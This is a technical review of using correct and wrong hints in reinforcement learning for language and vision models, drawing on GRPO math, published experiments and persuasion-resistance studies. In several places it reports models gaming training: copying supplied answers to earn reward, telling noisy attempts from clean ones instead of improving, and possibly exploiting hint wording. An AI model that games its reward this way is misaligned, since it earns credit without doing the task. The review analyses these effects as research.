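Average reward shows which behaviour pays, but GRPO learns only from groups whose attempts earn different rewards. If each attempt at a prompt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Both *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* and *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* derive this formula. Its value is highest at $p = 0.5$, so a hint that makes a question too easy removes the training signal, as does a question that is too hard.

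The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time with a correct hint, 70% with no hint and 40% with a wrong hint. For groups of eight, the formula gives:

| Hint | Accuracy | Groups with mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 34% |
| None | 70% | 94% |
| Wrong | 40% | 98% |

If a developer uses equal numbers of correct and wrong hints, about three quarters of the hinted groups that produce an update have wrong hints. Zhao and colleagues used four kinds of hint in training (correct and wrong captions, correct and wrong reasoning prefixes), each with 10% of questions. With the accuracies assumed here, 8% of the groups that produced an update would have had a correct hint, 24% a wrong hint, and 68% no hint.

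The number of mixed groups is a reasonable first measure because each one carries the same total weight. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* defines a group's "advantage energy" as the average of its squared advantages. This is 1 for every mixed group and 0 for every uniform one, ignoring the tiny constant in the denominator. For example, seven successes and one failure receive advantages of +0.38 and −2.65, while three successes and five failures receive +1.29 and −0.77, but the average square is 1 in both cases.

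Equal energy does not mean an equal effect on how the model treats hints, though. Let $f$ be the model's tendency to follow them. Averaged over all the groups that could occur, and leaving clipping aside, GRPO's push on this tendency is

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[s]}{p(1-p)} \cdot \frac{dp}{df}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. If the model otherwise ignores hints, following more often raises accuracy with correct hints at a rate of $1-a = 0.3$ and lowers it with wrong hints at a rate of $a = 0.7$. At the accuracies in the table, each question with a correct hint then pushes the model towards following by about 0.74 units, and each question with a wrong hint pushes it away by about 1.32. Wrong hints still dominate, but by less than two to one, whereas the count of mixed groups suggested almost three to one. Few groups with correct hints contain a failure, but when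 one does, GRPO strongly penalises the attempt that did not follow the hint.

The balance also reverses on hard questions. If a model succeeds 5% of the time unaided, 50% with a correct hint and 2% with a wrong one, then 99% of groups with correct hints have mixed outcomes, compared with 15% of groups with wrong hints. Correct hints drive the learning here, which is why developers use them where every attempt would otherwise fail. In a training set with both easy and hard questions, wrong hints could mostly teach the model to resist hints on the easy questions, while correct hints teach it to rely on them on the hard ones.

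An average accuracy doesn't show how accuracy varies between questions. A model could score 70% by always getting seven questions in ten right and always getting the other three wrong, and then no group would have mixed outcomes. More generally, because the formula's curve is concave, variation between questions makes the share of mixed groups lower than the formula gives for the average accuracy. The percentages in the table apply to a single question, or to many questions of equal difficulty.

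The real proportions would be simple to measure, since a training program already records every reward and could log the share of mixed groups for each kind of hint. Zhao and colleagues published training curves for accuracy, entropy and consistency between reasoning and answer, but that share can't be determined from them.

### Evidence from distorted images

The closest measurement used damaged images instead of misleading text. In *NoisyRollout*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on 2,100 geometry problems. For each problem, the model made six attempts with the original diagram and six with a copy distorted by random noise. The researchers calculated advantages across all twelve rewards as one group, then updated the model as though it had produced every attempt in response to the clean diagram. They reduced the noise over the course of training.

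Average accuracy over six sets of test questions was 58.5%, compared with 56.3% for ordinary GRPO with twelve attempts at the clean diagram. When the researchers repeated the comparison with four different orderings of the data, the gain on the five sets from outside the training domain was between 1.2 and 2.0 points each time. Making the model's sampling more random did not produce the same benefit. The best setting they tried without noise averaged 56.7%.

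To find out which attempts were responsible for the learning, Liu and colleagues compared the model's parameters before and after a stretch of training. They restarted from the earlier point, trained with the loss from only the clean attempts or only the noisy ones, and measured how far each moved the parameters in the direction of the full update. The noisy attempts contributed more throughout, with the widest gap early on, when the noise was strong, and a narrower one towards the end.

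The result is direct evidence that equal numbers of attempts under two conditions can contribute unequally to learning. It doesn't confirm the calculation for hints, because the clean and noisy attempts are pooled and share a baseline. Noisy attempts also train the model towards text it would have been less likely to write after seeing the clean diagram, and this alone could make their updates larger.

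The researchers also varied the proportion of noisy attempts:

| Noisy attempts out of 12 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.3% |
| 3 | 57.4% |
| 6 | 58.5% |
| 9 | 57.9% |
| 12 | 57.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an even split is best, but the difference between six and nine is 0.6 points, and changing the order of the data moved a similar average by up to 0.8. They attribute part of the method's success to the contrast between clean and noisy attempts at the same problem. In the last row, however, a group with no clean attempts achieved about two thirds of the gain, so most of the benefit evidently doesn't depend on that contrast.

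### One hint per group, or several

A developer who trains with hints must decide whether all the attempts in a group see the same one. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* gives the whole group one hint, and supports this with the concavity of the mixed-outcome formula, which implies that at a given average success rate, hints of varying strength yield fewer groups with mixed outcomes than hints of equal strength. That argument favours hints of equal strength, but it doesn't count against giving each attempt its own hint. Using the accuracies assumed earlier, separate groups for correct and wrong hints have mixed outcomes 66% of the time on average, while a pooled group of four attempts with a correct hint and four with a wrong one has mixed outcomes 98% of the time.

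The better reason for separate groups is that pooling shifts credit from resisting false captions to accepting true ones. Suppose four attempts are given the true caption "two chairs" and all answer 2, while four are given the false caption "five chairs" and only one answers 2. In a pooled group, every correct attempt has an advantage of +0.77 and every wrong one has −1.29, so the four attempts with the true caption gain credit even if they only copied it. In separate groups, those four would have an advantage of zero, and the one correct attempt with the false caption would have +1.73.

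Pooling has one advantage when the model follows every caption. Separate groups then contain only successes or only failures, so the model learns nothing from them. The pooled group gives +1 to attempts that copied a true caption and −1 to those that copied a false one. If the update keeps each attempt paired with its own caption, these rewards provide a signal to treat true and false captions differently, but no information about how to find the right answer when the caption is false.

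Several methods compare hinted and unhinted attempts separately. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, sample one group of attempts at a mathematics problem with half of its solution as a hint and another group without it. They calculate advantages within each group and add the two losses. *Teach to Learn* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which the model retries problems it failed on every attempt, this time with a hint, and the hinted attempts form their own term in the loss. Separate advantages mean that unhinted attempts are not judged against hinted ones, but both losses change the same parameters and can still push them in opposite directions. Le and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the two losses do not compete because the advantages are independent.

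The prompt used for the update matters as much as the grouping. Liu and colleagues always use the clean image. Doing the same with captions would mean updating the model as if it had never seen one, which might improve its reading of photographs but would give it no direct practice in responding to captions. The update would also treat the model's text as a response to a different prompt from the one that produced it. According to *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, dropping the hint at this stage makes training markedly less stable. Liu and colleagues met a similar problem when they kept the noise constant instead of reducing it. Accuracy on the geometry test fell to 43.9%, compared with 54.9% for the full method and 51.4% for ordinary GRPO.

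They also tried updating each attempt on the image that had produced it, which is the natural choice when training with hints, and saw no meaningful improvement over ordinary GRPO. They suspect that this weakened the comparison within the group, but they tested few settings. They were trying to improve accuracy on clean images, so the failure is only weak evidence about whether the same design would teach a model to handle bad images.

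### Choosing the mixture

The hint rate, the share of questions with any hint, changes the size of the incentives but not their order. Zhao and colleagues used 40%. At that rate, with an even mixture, four options and 70% accuracy, a model that follows every hint loses 20 points on hinted questions, or 8 points overall. A higher rate would strengthen the pressure against following hints but leave fewer questions that the model must answer without one. Unhinted questions also reduce reliance on hints, and Le and colleagues describe training on the plain version of each problem as a form of regularisation.

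With the accuracies assumed earlier, no single share of correct hints can both make hints uninformative and produce equal numbers of mixed-outcome groups from correct and wrong hints. In four-option questions, hints are uninformative when a quarter of them are correct. At that share, correct hints would supply only about 10% of the hinted groups with mixed outcomes, so the model would get little practice in accepting good advice. Equal numbers would require about 75% of hints to be correct, but the model could then earn 75% by following every hint, more than the 70% it earns by ignoring them.

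If correct hints were attached mainly to hard questions, where they produce more mixed groups, and wrong hints to easy ones, the difficulty of a question would indicate whether its hint was correct. The model could then earn reward by following hints whenever it was unsure. The number of options can also indicate how reliable a hint is. With an even split of correct and wrong hints, the hinted option in a two-option question is as likely to be right as the other, but in a four-option question it is three times as likely to be right as each of the others. Setting the share of correct hints separately for each number of options removes that difference.

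Wording could also reveal which hints are correct. If wrong captions are longer, vaguer or more emphatic than correct ones, the model can sort them by style. A model that did this perfectly would follow every correct hint and rule out every wrong one, reaching 89% accuracy in the four-option example. It would get only 76.5% by imperfectly checking captions against photographs, so training would favour the stylistic rule.

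Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by having one language model, Qwen3, write both kinds of hint from the same instructions. Qwen3 received a question and a proposed answer, either the right one or a wrong option drawn at random, and wrote a caption and a reasoning prefix to support that answer. The instructions did not indicate whether the answer was right, and they limited the model to content from the question and answer.

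The text of a hint can still reveal whether it is correct. A randomly chosen answer may be implausible whatever the photograph shows, such as a cat below a sofa when cats usually sit on top, and Qwen3 may phrase an unlikely claim more cautiously. A developer can check for this by training a classifier to predict whether a hint is correct from the question and the hint, without the image. If the classifier is more accurate than expected from the share of correct hints, the text contains information about which hints are correct.

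Liu and colleagues encountered a related shortcut. In an early version of their method, they subtracted a small amount, such as 0.1, from the reward of every noisy attempt, hoping to sharpen the contrast with clean ones. Training quickly diverged. They say the model had learned to tell noisy attempts from clean ones instead of improving its perception or reasoning.

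## Training with correct hints only

Developers train with correct hints alone mainly so that GRPO can learn from problems that the model would otherwise fail on every attempt. Such problems are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics training set, and it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, a weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, never solved 40% of its training problems during an entire GRPO run.

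Qu and colleagues first tried methods that don't use hints. Adding a bonus for more varied output and loosening the clipping limit each made the model's text increasingly random without making more problems solvable. They also mixed 256 hard problems with 256 easier ones, hoping that skills would carry over. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off below what it achieved when trained on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already earn reward while progress on the others stalls.

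Qu and colleagues' own method gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and an instruction to build on it. Training includes each hard problem both with and without this opening. The model learns only from its own continuations, not by imitating the human text. Qu and colleagues attribute the gains on problems without the opening to the model's tendency to backtrack. A model that starts partway through a solution often reconsiders the earlier steps, so it reaches states that it could also reach unaided, and what it learns there still helps when it has no opening.

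With 16 attempts per problem, the method solved 10% more of the hard training problems than standard training. On recent competition problems, single-attempt accuracy was up to 58%, compared with 48% for the model before training. That gap includes whatever ordinary GRPO would have added, so it overstates the hints' contribution.

### How much the hint reveals

A correct hint can range from a general suggestion to the answer itself. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng et al., 2025) compared four kinds of hint, using them in training and removing them for the test. One of the paper's problems describes three teams whose players receive coloured balls and asks what percentage of all the balls are yellow and of Type A. The answer is 14.35%.

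| Kind of hint | Content in this example | Rank by accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract cue | Count the yellow balls, count all the balls across the teams, then divide | 1 |
| Partial steps | The first quarter of a worked solution, including 72 × 4 = 288 | 2 |
| Explanation | The whole calculation, with the answer | 3 |
| Answer | "14.35%", with a warning not to accept it blindly | 4 |

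Chen and colleagues conclude that the more a hint reveals about the answer, the less the model learns. When the prompt contained the answer, the model often repeated it, which earned the reward in training but was useless in the test. The warning didn't prevent this, presumably because copying still earned full reward.

However, this ranking may partly reflect how the experiment was set up. The explanations replaced failed attempts instead of being added to the question, so they may have done poorly partly because the model was trained on text it would not have written. The way the researchers built their groups could also have made the answer hints more harmful. When every attempt at a problem fails, their method repeats the group with the hint but leaves one attempt without it, so that the rewards are less likely to be all equal. If seven attempts copy a supplied answer and the unhinted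 one fails, GRPO reinforces the copying and heavily penalises the unhinted attempt. If all eight attempts had been given the answer and copied it, their rewards would have been equal and the group would have produced no update.

Results from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* suggest that the amount of detail in a hint matters little as long as the hint doesn't give the answer. In its method, SAGE, the model reads a reference solution and writes hints for itself at three levels of detail. One problem is to find every base $b$ above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The weakest hint is to rewrite both numerals as expressions in $b$. The medium hint adds that a suitable combination of the two expressions cancels $b$. The most detailed hint sets up the subtraction, which leaves $b+7$ dividing a constant, and includes the next step, listing the divisors.

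The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,500 problems for which ordinary training had never produced a correct attempt. Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics questions, without hints, was 53.3% before training and 54.1% after training without hints. With hints it was higher in every case:

| Who wrote the hints | Weak | Medium | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as it currently stood | 56.7% | 56.4% | 57.1% |
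| The model before training | 55.6% | 54.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 56.5% | 56.3% |

The detailed hints did about as well as the weak ones or better, which conflicts with the idea that revealing less is always better. Both sets of results fit a narrower rule that a hint should leave the model some reasoning to do before it can earn the reward.

The effect of a hint also depends on which part of the solution it reveals. StepHint (2025) gives the model the opening steps of a correct solution. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* compared it with its own method, which reveals the steps that are hardest to find, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, data and computing budget. Average accuracy was 58.8% when the hint revealed the first 25% of the steps and 62.6% when it revealed selected steps. The proposed explanation is that solutions often begin with routine work and the decisive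 idea comes later. This is plausible, although the comparison comes from the developers of the winning method. Chen and colleagues also used the first quarter of a solution as their partial-step hint, so a better choice of steps might have changed how that hint ranked.

For problems with images, the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes five levels of hints. The first directs the model to the central concept or the key features of the image, the next three suggest a strategy, a formula and a first step, and the fifth gives the complete solution. The developers raise the level until the model answers correctly and treat that level as the minimum help it needs. This keeps most hints modest, but when the model needs the complete solution, it can answer without using the image.

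### When to give the hint

Correct hints can also make training worse. Chen and colleagues varied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct received abstract cues. The table compares those results with their results for GRPO without hints.

| Training | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Hints on every problem, from the start | 53.4% | 24.8% |
| Hints on every problem, once GRPO has stopped improving | 53.1% | 26.6% |
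| Hints only where every attempt fails, from the start | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Hints only where every attempt fails, once GRPO has stopped improving | 58.0% | 28.3% |

Only the last arrangement beat training without hints, and its lead on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, is too small to mean much. Giving hints on every problem lowered the MATH-500 score by more than three points. Chen and colleagues suggest that unnecessary hints interfere with learning to solve problems independently.

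With the best arrangement, hints the model wrote itself raised average accuracy on six question sets by 0.8 to 1.8 points compared with GRPO, depending on the model. Hints from OpenAI's o4-mini raised it by 1.4 to 3.4 points. Chen and colleagues also report that hints extend the range of questions a model can solve, counting a question as solved if any of 1,024 attempts is correct. On GPQA, the model solved 63.4% of questions after ordinary GRPO and 95.2% after training with o4-mini's hints. But GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing would almost certainly hit the right one within 1,024 attempts. The increase could therefore come from the model giving more varied answers rather than from learning more science.

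SAGE adjusts the strength of the hint to each problem. The model first tries without a hint. If every attempt fails, it tries with a weak hint, then a medium one, then a detailed one, and stops as soon as any attempt succeeds. Training this way takes 2.3 times as long as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A faster version raises the hint level by one when fewer than 35% of the attempts in the previous pass through the data succeeded. It takes 1.2 times as long as GRPO but improves the model less.

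The same experiments included Scaf-GRPO, an earlier method that adds hinted attempts to groups that have failed. With hints from GPT-5.2, it scored slightly lower than plain GRPO on mathematics for all three models tested. The SAGE researchers suspect that these hints revealed too much, because the model's output became unusually uniform. They also object to placing hinted and unhinted attempts in the same group, which Chen and colleagues do as well.

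SAGE keeps the hint in the prompt when it updates the model. In a test on the 4,500 hardest problems, dropping the hint during the update lowered average accuracy from 59.2% to 56.5%. However, keeping the hint means that the update makes the model more likely to write successful solutions when a hint is present, but doesn't directly train it to do so without one.

### When success with a hint carries over

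*ADHint* (2025) gives the model part of another model's reasoning as a hint and has it continue from there. The paper includes an example of a problem that the model fails alone but solves with the hint, and describes this as learning the knowledge needed for the problem. The example shows only that the model can finish a solution that another model began, which is a different skill from solving the problem from the start.

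*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* presents HiLL, a method that trains two models together, a reasoner that solves problems and a hint-writer that helps it. When all eight of the reasoner's attempts at a problem fail, the hint-writer reads the question, one failed attempt and a reference solution, then writes four hints. The reasoner makes eight new attempts with each hint. It then trains on the eight attempts made with the highest-scoring hint, while the hint-writer trains on the scores of all four hints.

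The score depends on hint reliance. For an attempt $\tau$ at question $q$ with hint $h$, this is

$$\rho(\tau) = \log P(\tau \mid q, h) - \log P(\tau \mid q)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the reasoner writes exactly that text. (The letter $q$ here stands for the question, not the share of correct hints.) A reliance near zero means that the reasoner could just as easily have written the solution without the hint. Suppose the hint is "try factoring the left-hand side". The reasoner might have thought of this anyway, so reliance is low. If the hint instead supplies the factors, the solution may depend on a step that the reasoner would hardly ever have taken alone.

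Let $p_h$ be the probability of success with the hint, $p$ the probability without it, and $\rho_c$ the average reliance over correct hinted attempts. The probability of a particular correct attempt is the probability of success times the probability of that attempt among the successes. Writing this for both prompts, dividing one by the other, taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$\rho_c = \log \frac{p_h}{p} + D$$

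where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the correct solutions written with the hint differ from those written without it. $D$ is never negative, so

$$p \ge p_h \, e^{-\rho_c}$$

For example, if a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 50% and the correct solutions look the same with or without it, then $D = 0$, $\rho_c$ is 3.9 and the formula returns exactly 1%. If the solutions instead differ by $D = 2$, the formula guarantees only 0.14%.

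The result holds for right-or-wrong rewards whenever the hint sometimes leads to success. But both probabilities describe the model at the same point in training, so the inequality doesn't predict what the model will be able to do after an update. It also implies that reliance must be high on the problems that most need hints, because $\log(p_h/p)$ is large when $p$ is close to zero and $p_h$ is not, however well chosen the hint is. The case for HiLL therefore rests partly on the intuition that reinforcing solutions the model could almost have written alone should help it more than reinforcing solutions it could not.

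In practice, HiLL divides reliance by the number of tokens in the attempt, so that long solutions don't count as more dependent merely because they are long. It then scores each hint as

$$R = \left[1 - \hat p_h^{\,8} - (1-\hat p_h)^8\right] \cdot e^{-\max(\hat\rho_c,\,0)/0.3}$$

where $\hat p_h$ is the share of the eight hinted attempts that succeed and $\hat\rho_c$ is the average reliance per token. The bracket is the probability of a group with mixed outcomes, and it equals 0.66 when one attempt in eight succeeds and 0.99 when four do. The other factor, the transfer weight, reduces the score of hints on which the solutions depend heavily. A hint that gives away the answer or a key intermediate result, or breaks the required format, scores −0.2.

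The inequality applies to total reliance on the hint, so it no longer holds once reliance is divided by the solution's length. Dividing by length can also hide the worst kind of dependence. Suppose a 1,000-token solution reads naturally without the hint, except that the hint supplied the final answer and raised its probability from one in a thousand to near certainty. Total reliance is about 6.9, which makes the guarantee almost worthless, but reliance per token is only 0.007 and the transfer weight is still 0.98. HiLL therefore depends on its separate rule against leaked answers.

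That rule doesn't catch every flawed hint. One published hint, offered as an example of conceptual guidance, concerns the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid and mentions "a result just above 25", but the correct length is exactly 25. The hint almost gives the answer away and is slightly wrong, yet one in eight attempts using it succeeded.

The table compares average accuracy without hints on six sets of mathematics questions and two broader sets, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The HiLL researchers took the figures for GRPO, Scaf-GRPO and SAGE from the SAGE paper and trained on the same 15,000 problems.

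| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, maths | Llama-3.2-3B, broader | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, broader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 22.5% | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 33.1% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5% | 31.0% | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.3% | 48.6% |
| HiLL without the transfer weight | 23.7% | 34.5% | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 35.3% | 44.2% | 51.0% |

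HiLL gains 2.7 and 3.1 points over GRPO on mathematics, and the transfer weight accounts for 0.9 and 1.5 of those points. With the weight, reliance on hints stayed low during training instead of rising steadily, and the hints became shorter and contained fewer formulas. Because the two versions differ only in how they score hints, this is the best available evidence that dependence on hints limits what a model keeps from training.

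The advantage over GRPO is less certain. Each method ran for 500 steps, but a step of HiLL took 3.8 times as long as a step of GRPO on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen, and GRPO might have improved with the extra computation. Both research groups also reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test questions, which tends to inflate every method's score.

The wording around a hint also affects how much a model relies on it. SAGE introduces its hints with "Here is a hint to help you:". HiLL dropped this line because it led the model to begin solutions with phrases such as "Given the hint", which make little sense when no hint is given.

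### Hints inside the model's own reasoning

In the methods above, the model learns to respond to hints from outside. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) instead places hints inside the text that the model learns to write. Its method, SPLICE, uses supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so the model learns by reproducing example solutions.

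A larger open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, wrote the solutions while Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its progress with a reference solution. When Qwen got stuck, the system cut its reasoning back to the last useful paragraph, inserted a hint and let it continue. Hints became stronger after each failure and weaker after progress. There were five levels, from a hint that gave only the next goal to one that included the worked step blocking the solution. Gemini reworded each hint to match Qwen's own reasoning, so the finished example reads as a single author's solution with no failed attempts.

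The writer often ended its reasoning as soon as a hint appeared, or began the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and returned to its previous idea. The researchers therefore blocked a list of such words and the marker that ends the reasoning for 200 tokens after each hint. The process produced accepted solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 competition problems, 1,362 of them with hints. On the remaining problems, the writer ignored or contradicted every hint, so the training set excludes those attempts.

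The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 2,009 of these solutions, after removing some obviously defective ones. It solved 64.4% of AIME problems, compared with 60.6% for the same model trained on the writer's unedited reasoning. Its average score on olympiad proofs rose from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7. Training only on the 768 problems that the writer had solved unaided gave 59.9% on the AIME and 1.04 on proofs. The hinted examples evidently helped on the AIME, but the margin on proofs over those 768 examples is small enough to be chance. The hinted set was also more than twice as large.

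After training, the model wrote hints to itself, in the style of the inserted ones, in 30.5% of its proof attempts and 22.2% of its AIME attempts, although it was given no hints in the test. Models trained on solutions without hints never did this. The self-written hints came mostly at difficult points, and the text after them was more exploratory. Mahdavi and colleagues counted the places where the model was very uncertain about its next token. Training roughly doubled their frequency in the paragraphs after a self-written hint, from 17 to 35 per thousand tokens, but halved it in ordinary text, from 7.7 to 3.6.

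It isn't clear that the self-written hints improve the answers. Attempts that contained them scored half a point higher on average, but most of this difference disappeared when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. The model tends to write hints on problems near the limit of its ability, where partial success is more likely anyway. The researchers have not run a direct test, which would repeat the training without teaching the model the hint passages.

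Too much hinting in the training data hurt the model's performance. Some examples contained repeated hints at the highest level without any progress. When the researchers removed 219 of these examples, the number of proof attempts that the model finished on its own rose from 820 to 927 out of 1,440.

The inserted hints included instructions to verify something before continuing, which might encourage checking. But every hint came from a reference solution, and the examples kept only reasoning that used the hints successfully. When the trained model writes its own hints, it has no reference solution to base them on, and it got almost no practice during training at discovering that such a hint is wrong.

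### Tests without hints and tests with wrong ones

HiLL, SAGE and the method of Chen and colleagues all remove hints at test time. This suits their purpose because it measures the model's own accuracy, but it doesn't measure how the trained model treats a hint when one appears. None of the three projects tested its models with wrong hints, and neither did the main experiments on SPLICE.

There is reason to expect that these models follow hints more readily than models trained with plain GRPO, since they saw no wrong hints in training and so never lost reward by following one. HiLL's penalty for reliance doesn't change this, because it trains the hint-writer to offer less revealing hints but takes no reward from the reasoner for depending on the hints it receives.

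The effect could still be small. The better methods give hints only on problems where every attempt has failed, and SAGE's models needed fewer hints as training went on. If a hint suggests a method, the model still has to do the calculation, which may reveal that the suggestion is bad. Accuracy without hints does not measure the effect, because a model can become better at solving problems and also more likely to trust wrong hints.

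*H$^2$R* (2026) gives eight models a hard question together with solutions to two simpler sub-questions. These solutions come either from a stronger model, and so may contain mistakes, or from the correct answers. Comparing the two indicates how much the quality of a hint matters. But the paper doesn't control which hints are wrong, and the models see the hints only when answering, not in training.

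The missing experiment would be easy to run because the code for SAGE, HiLL and the method of Chen and colleagues is public. A researcher could give models trained with these methods an empty hint, a correct hint and a wrong hint, all in the format used in training. Running the same test on a model trained with plain GRPO on the same problems would show how much of any tendency to follow wrong hints came from training with correct ones.

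## Training with incorrect hints only

A model that sees only wrong hints in training never gains anything by accepting one. Zhao and colleagues expected such a model to "invert" or distrust every caption, but none of their three training runs tested this, because two had no hints and one had both correct and wrong ones.

Their prediction covers two outcomes, since the model could either ignore captions or invert them. Only tests with correct captions can distinguish these, because ignoring a correct caption leaves accuracy where it would be without one, while inverting it lowers accuracy.

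Inverting the hint works best on questions with two options. For example, one question in the paper's supplementary material asks whether a lamp is above a table, and a false caption states that it is not. If every such caption is false, the model can answer "yes" without looking at the photograph.

### Resisting and accepting persuasion

The clearest comparison of one-sided and mixed training comes from research on text. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small language models discuss trivia questions. They collected alternative replies at each turn, which produced a tree of possible conversations for each question. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it.

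The training data consisted of pairs of alternative replies with different scores. The model first learned to imitate the better reply in each pair, then underwent direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Resist-only training used pairs in which the better reply resisted a wrong suggestion, and accept-only training used pairs in which it accepted a right one. Persuasion-balanced training used both kinds of pairs in equal proportion.

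In half of the test dialogues, the model had already given the right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model had given a wrong answer and the other speaker argued for the right one. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Training | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
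| Mistral-7B | Accept-only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Resist-only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accept-only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
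| Llama-3.1-70B | Accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training raised the two smaller models' accuracy by 39 and 28 points when the hint was incorrect, but lowered it by 43 and 40 points when the hint was correct. The largest model's accuracy fell in both cases. Its results varied widely between runs, and in some runs it ended up refusing to answer any questions.

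A test that used only wrong suggestions would have missed most of this damage. When an adversary argued for false claims, the untrained 70-billion-parameter model adopted them 61% of the time. This fell to 15% after resist-only training and 23% after balanced training, so the resist-only model looks better on such a test. Its refusals may have helped lower its rate, since it can't adopt a false answer when it gives none.

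The balanced test doesn't show whether the resist-only models ignored suggestions or inverted them. Whenever the suggestion was correct, the model had started from a wrong answer, so it would fail whether it kept that answer or avoided the suggested one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that in debates between two models, the resist-only model always disagreed with its partner. That is closer to inverting, because a model that ignored its partner would still sometimes reach the same answer. In one example, the other speaker correctly named Martin Peters as England's other scorer in the 1966 World Cup final, and the resist-only model replied that the goal was an own goal by a German player.

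After balanced training, the probabilities that the 8-billion-parameter model assigned to its own answer and the proposed one predicted almost perfectly whether it would change its answer. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Balanced training did not teach the models to check suggestions against outside evidence, which they did not have.

### Vision models that reject corrections

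Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, found a similar drawback in image questions. Their benchmark, MM-SY, has 1,500 simple questions with four options each. After the model answers, the user insists on a wrong option if the model was right, and on the right option if it was wrong.

The researchers tried three ways to make an open model, LLaVA-1.5, less deferential. They told it in the prompt to be confident, they added 1,000 example dialogues to its supervised fine-tuning data, and they trained it with DPO on 10,000 examples.

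| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | First answer correct | Gives up a right answer | Accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Confident prompt | 84.7% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.1% | 25.4% | 42.1% |
| DPO | 84.3% | 5.4% | 1.7% |

The original model accepted nearly all corrections and errors, and after DPO it rejected almost all of them. Only the fine-tuned version accepted corrections substantially more often than errors.

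However, the training may not have used only wrong hints. Li and colleagues define a training objective that gives equal weight to refusing wrong suggestions and accepting right ones. Yet they also say the fine-tuning data teaches confident responses to deliberately incorrect input, and the sample replies they list as preferred in DPO all refuse the user's suggestion. If the training really did also teach the model to accept right suggestions, the result is more troubling, because the model became stubborn anyway.

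Their analysis of the model's internals suggests why resistance and stubbornness go together. After fine-tuning or DPO, the upper layers gave more attention weight to the image relative to the text, so the image contributed more to the model's processing. When the researchers increased the image's weight directly in those layers, without any training, the model gave up right answers 30 points less often, but it also accepted corrections 32 points less often. The added weight made the model less responsive to the user in general, and no better at telling good suggestions from bad.

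### Ignoring or inverting

In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) included correct user opinions on questions the models could already answer, which the two earlier studies did not do. They fine-tuned two open vision models on image questions paired with misleading user opinions, using the true answer as the target. They then tested the models on yes/no questions, some with an added sentence such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." The scores below are out of 2,200 and combine accuracy on single questions with accuracy on pairs of questions about the same image.

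| Model | Training | No opinion | Correct opinion | Wrong opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Original | 1,847 | 2,025 | 1,261 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Fine-tuned | 1,754 | 1,774 | 1,747 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 1,442 | 1,867 | 952 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 1,320 | 1,322 | 1,319 |

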